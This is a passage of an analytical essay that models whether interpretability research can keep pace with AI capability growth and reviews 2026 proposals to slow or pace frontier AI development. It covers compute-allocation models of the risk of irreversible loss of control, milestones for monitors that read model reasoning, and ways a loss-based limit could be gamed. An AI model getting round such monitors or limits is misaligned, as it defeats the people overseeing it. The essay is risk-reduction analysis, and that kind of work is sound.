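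## Forecasting the effect of moving resources or slowing capability research

If interpretability is falling behind, funders and companies can put more resources into it, or companies can slow capability research. A forecaster can compare the two by their effect on coverage, the knowledge available as a share of the knowledge needed.

### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose a field permanently triples its research effort, which then keeps growing at its old rate. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 3^λ, but the growth of knowledge eventually falls back to its old rate, r × g_R. On that long-run path,

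θ R^λ I^(−β) = r g_R, so I = (θ R^λ / (r g_R))^(1/β)

Multiplying R by m therefore multiplies I by m^(λ/β), or m^r. With r = 1, permanently tripling effort eventually makes the knowledge stock three times as large as it would have been, but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. With r = 0.8, the stock ends up 2.4 times as large.

The gain arrives slowly. If the field starts on its long-run path, after t years the stock exceeds what it would have been by a factor of

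[m^λ − (m^λ − 1) e^(−λ g_R t)]^(1/β)

With r = 1, λ = 0.5 and effort growing by 50% a year, tripling effort makes the stock 1.3 times as large as it would otherwise have been after one year, 1.5 times after two and 2.2 times after five.

Knowledge grows faster in the long run only if effort grows faster indefinitely. Moving resources within a company can't achieve this, because a team's share can't exceed 100%. A team with 6% of a company's compute that doubled its share every year would have 96% after four years, and from then on its compute could grow only as fast as the company's.

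A higher level of knowledge still helps, but if the field is falling behind, it offsets the growing gap for only a limited time. With the middle values for full reverse-engineering, knowledge grows at 0.53 a year and the knowledge needed grows at 1.30. Tripling effort eventually multiplies knowledge by 1.7 (with r = 0.5), which offsets about eight and a half months of growth in the gap.

### Comparing the two interventions

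A model's danger depends on what it can do, so the table compares coverage at a fixed level of capability, 1,000 times today's effective compute, instead of at a fixed date. It uses the middle values for particular safety questions, and coverage starts at 1. Slower capability growth means that effective compute grows 3.7-fold each year instead of 13.5-fold, which halves g_E.

| Intervention | Years until the model arrives | Coverage if knowledge now grows at 30% a year | Coverage if knowledge now grows at 84% a year |
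|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability effort triples | 2.7 | 0.97 | 3.4 |
| Growth of capabilities halves | 5.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Both | 5.3 | 3.4 | 15 |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, and every input is either taken from other work or illustrative. In both columns, halving g_E has a larger effect than tripling effort, because it gives researchers twice as long to work with AI assistants of each strength.

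Interpretability uses a small part of a company's resources, however, so tripling it would take far less from other work than halving the growth of capabilities would. Finding the people to triple it would be harder. If a company tripled only the compute, effort would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, assuming equal weights and σ between 0.5 and 1.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how compute is divided among safety research, capability research and serving customers. It does not separate interpretability from other safety research, such as alignment or testing, so its results can't show how much a given amount of interpretability research would reduce risk.

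In the model, a company's total compute, C, doubles every six months. A share x goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. Under the reference policy, which Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It rises at the rate

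dF/dt = φ(F) (xC)^0.5

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. At full speed, the period takes 18 months. Halving the research share extends it only to 22.1 months, because with an exponent of 0.5, half the compute still produces 71% of the speed, and the slower company has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

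Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

dS/dt = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 (s/0.05)^0.5]

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already:

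hazard = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it accumulates every month. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long that takes. Slower progress therefore prolongs exposure to existing models, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow. A year of safety research at full speed adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

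### Why early spending does more

Gan looked for the best policy under a fixed budget, in which customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, this budget allows safety research a constant 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the budget early lowers the probability to 51%. That policy starts with over a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, using more of the budget early lowers it to 14%.

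Both results arise because early spending cuts the cumulative hazard H by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger. But this advantage is modest in Gan's scenario, because three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which starts around month 15, so even knowledge gained that late protects against most of it. The growth of compute also favours using compute for safety research early. Learning depends on the share of compute in safety research, so the company learns as much from a 15% share in month 0 as in month 15, when that share is 5.7 times as many chips. Gan notes that this second advantage disappears if the learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute.

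This assumption also changes the long-run effect of spending. If S measures protection on a logarithmic scale, then e^S grows at a constant rate while the safety share stays constant. A permanent rise in the share therefore raises the growth rate forever, whereas in the basic equation it only raises the level, and this difference matters more over longer periods.

### How far the result rests on judgement

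Gan assumed the 50%, 5% and 45% shares. The 75% probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the risk is 40% under strict safety rules. Gan interpreted these rules as a 12-month pause at the start and chose the productivity of safety research to match the 40% figure. If the figure in the example had been 60%, a year of safety research would cut later hazard by roughly a third instead of almost two-thirds.

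The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating risk. For example, it can compare taking the extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the period by only 0.11 months, or about three days. Whether customers lose more from that delay than from giving up the compute themselves depends on whether the chips used for capability research can serve them once the period ends. If the chips can, the delay is the larger loss and it is better to take the compute from customers. If they can't, it is better to cut capability research too, although with the best timing this lowers the risk by only another 0.9 percentage points.

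The answer also depends on research's current share of compute spending. Above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source either way. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64%.

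Jones, whose 1995 equation the calculations here use, considered in 2025 how much to spend on reducing AI risk. As Gan describes this literature, growth models of existential risk trade safety against consumption, whereas Gan's company trades it against services to customers. In some of the earlier growth models, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer and values extra consumption less. Gan's policy shifts resources away from safety over time, partly because the danger in the model ends after the 18 months. In both cases, the right amount to spend depends on how much safety a given amount buys, which is uncertain.

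### If safety research is less productive

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), addresses this uncertainty by considering a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months.

Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all 5.8 take about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months (18 plus the 12 allowed). If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling in that time.

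A company can come close to that minimum by first putting all its compute into safety research and then following the full-speed development path. Since its compute quadruples every year, if it starts a year late it can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This policy needs safety research to be at most 21% more productive than the minimum. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

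*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares increasing safety research with slowing development in a race between three companies. Requiring every company to give 25% of its compute to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. A common limit on capability research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interests, lowers it to 4% but lengthens the period from 18 months to 69.

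The 4% figure depends heavily on assuming that safety research never gets harder. At a constant rate of 0.086 a month, protection doubles every eight months, and after 69 months it has cut the hazard by a factor of about 380. If later discoveries were harder, as the basic equation assumes when β is high, the same delay would reduce the hazard less. The result also requires every company to slow down, because when only one does, its rivals slow down only partially.

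### When interpretability also improves capabilities

Interpretability research can make models more capable as well as easier to understand. For example, finding faulty training data helps a company train a better model. Let p be the percentage rise in effective compute that results from 1% more interpretability effort. In the long run, the extra effort raises knowledge by r%, and the better AI assistants add another r × η × p%. The knowledge needed rises by δ × p%. Extra spending therefore still narrows the gap if

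r > p (δ − r η)

If r × η is at least as large as δ, this is true however large the spillover. With the middle values, p has to be below 1.33 for full reverse-engineering, but only below 16 for particular safety questions. No one has measured p, but interpretability is a small part of AI research, so 1% more of it is unlikely to raise effective compute by even 1%.

A single discovery could have a larger effect than this average. Suppose an interpretability result made training 10% more efficient. At the base growth rate, each new level of capability would arrive about 13 days sooner, and understanding the newest model would take 2.4% more knowledge if δ is 0.25. The result would still narrow the gap if it increased interpretability knowledge by more than 2.4%. The risk is greater in the short run because a company can use a better training method immediately.

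Gan also finds that spillovers, in which safety research advances capabilities too, matter when a regulator has to fix the compute shares in advance. Under one set of assumptions, not knowing whether spillovers exist could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. In the cases without spillovers, uncertainty about the other features of safety research raises the risk by at most 0.15 points. Spillovers have benefits in this model as well. They reduce the delay and the loss to customers, which would lead an informed regulator to choose more safety research.

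### Limits that depend on understanding

Companies could agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they understand their models better, instead of slowing down by a set amount. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

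In November, OpenAI's chief scientist made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It calls for limits based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen data after pretraining) and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

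The keep-pace condition indicates how strict such limits could be. If companies had to maintain their coverage for full reverse-engineering, effective compute could grow only about 1.7-fold a year in the middle case, compared with 13.5-fold now. For particular safety questions, the long-run condition would require no slowdown. The proposal's effect therefore depends mostly on the milestone.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithmic measure of pretraining loss published by OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025.

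In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it isn't affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. To show how much capability can differ at similar loss, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index, where a 22-point difference would correspond to about 30 times the effective compute.

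Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset. They worry more about manipulation. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinitely bad score. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler manipulation.

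The limit's benefit could also shrink because companies would keep improving their training methods while it was in place. When they lifted it, capabilities could jump back close to their previous trend, and the newest model would then be almost as hard to understand as if there had been no limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that the limit would be harmful overall only if the faster progress afterward did more harm than the extra time did good, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or never lift it.

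Limiting the compute for capability research would also slow the search for better methods. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. Under Gan's equation, a cut of that size would lengthen an 18-month period to about 25 months.

### How much time the current plans buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least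 six weeks.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even in the middle case for safety questions, interpretability knowledge grows by less than 1% in three days.

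The waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated this effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
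|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day commitment far too small. Lifland would also like longer periods, but thinks 14 days has some value and gives companies practice at pacing.

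A delay is most useful to interpretability when it comes shortly before a dangerous model arrives. In the middle case for safety questions, a one-year pause in capability growth just before that point roughly doubles the knowledge available. A much earlier one-year pause eventually raises that knowledge by only 38%, because researchers also get the strongest AI assistants later. This differs from Gan's advice to spend early on safety, which assumes research is equally productive throughout.

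Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Whether that is enough time for interpretability depends on how far researchers are from the knowledge they need and how fast their knowledge is growing. Suppose they have a third of what they need, human-directed effort grows by 50% a year, and AI assistance stays at its present level during a pause. They would need a pause of about 1.6 years to close the gap if knowledge is now growing at 84% a year, and about 3.6 years if it is growing at 30%. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
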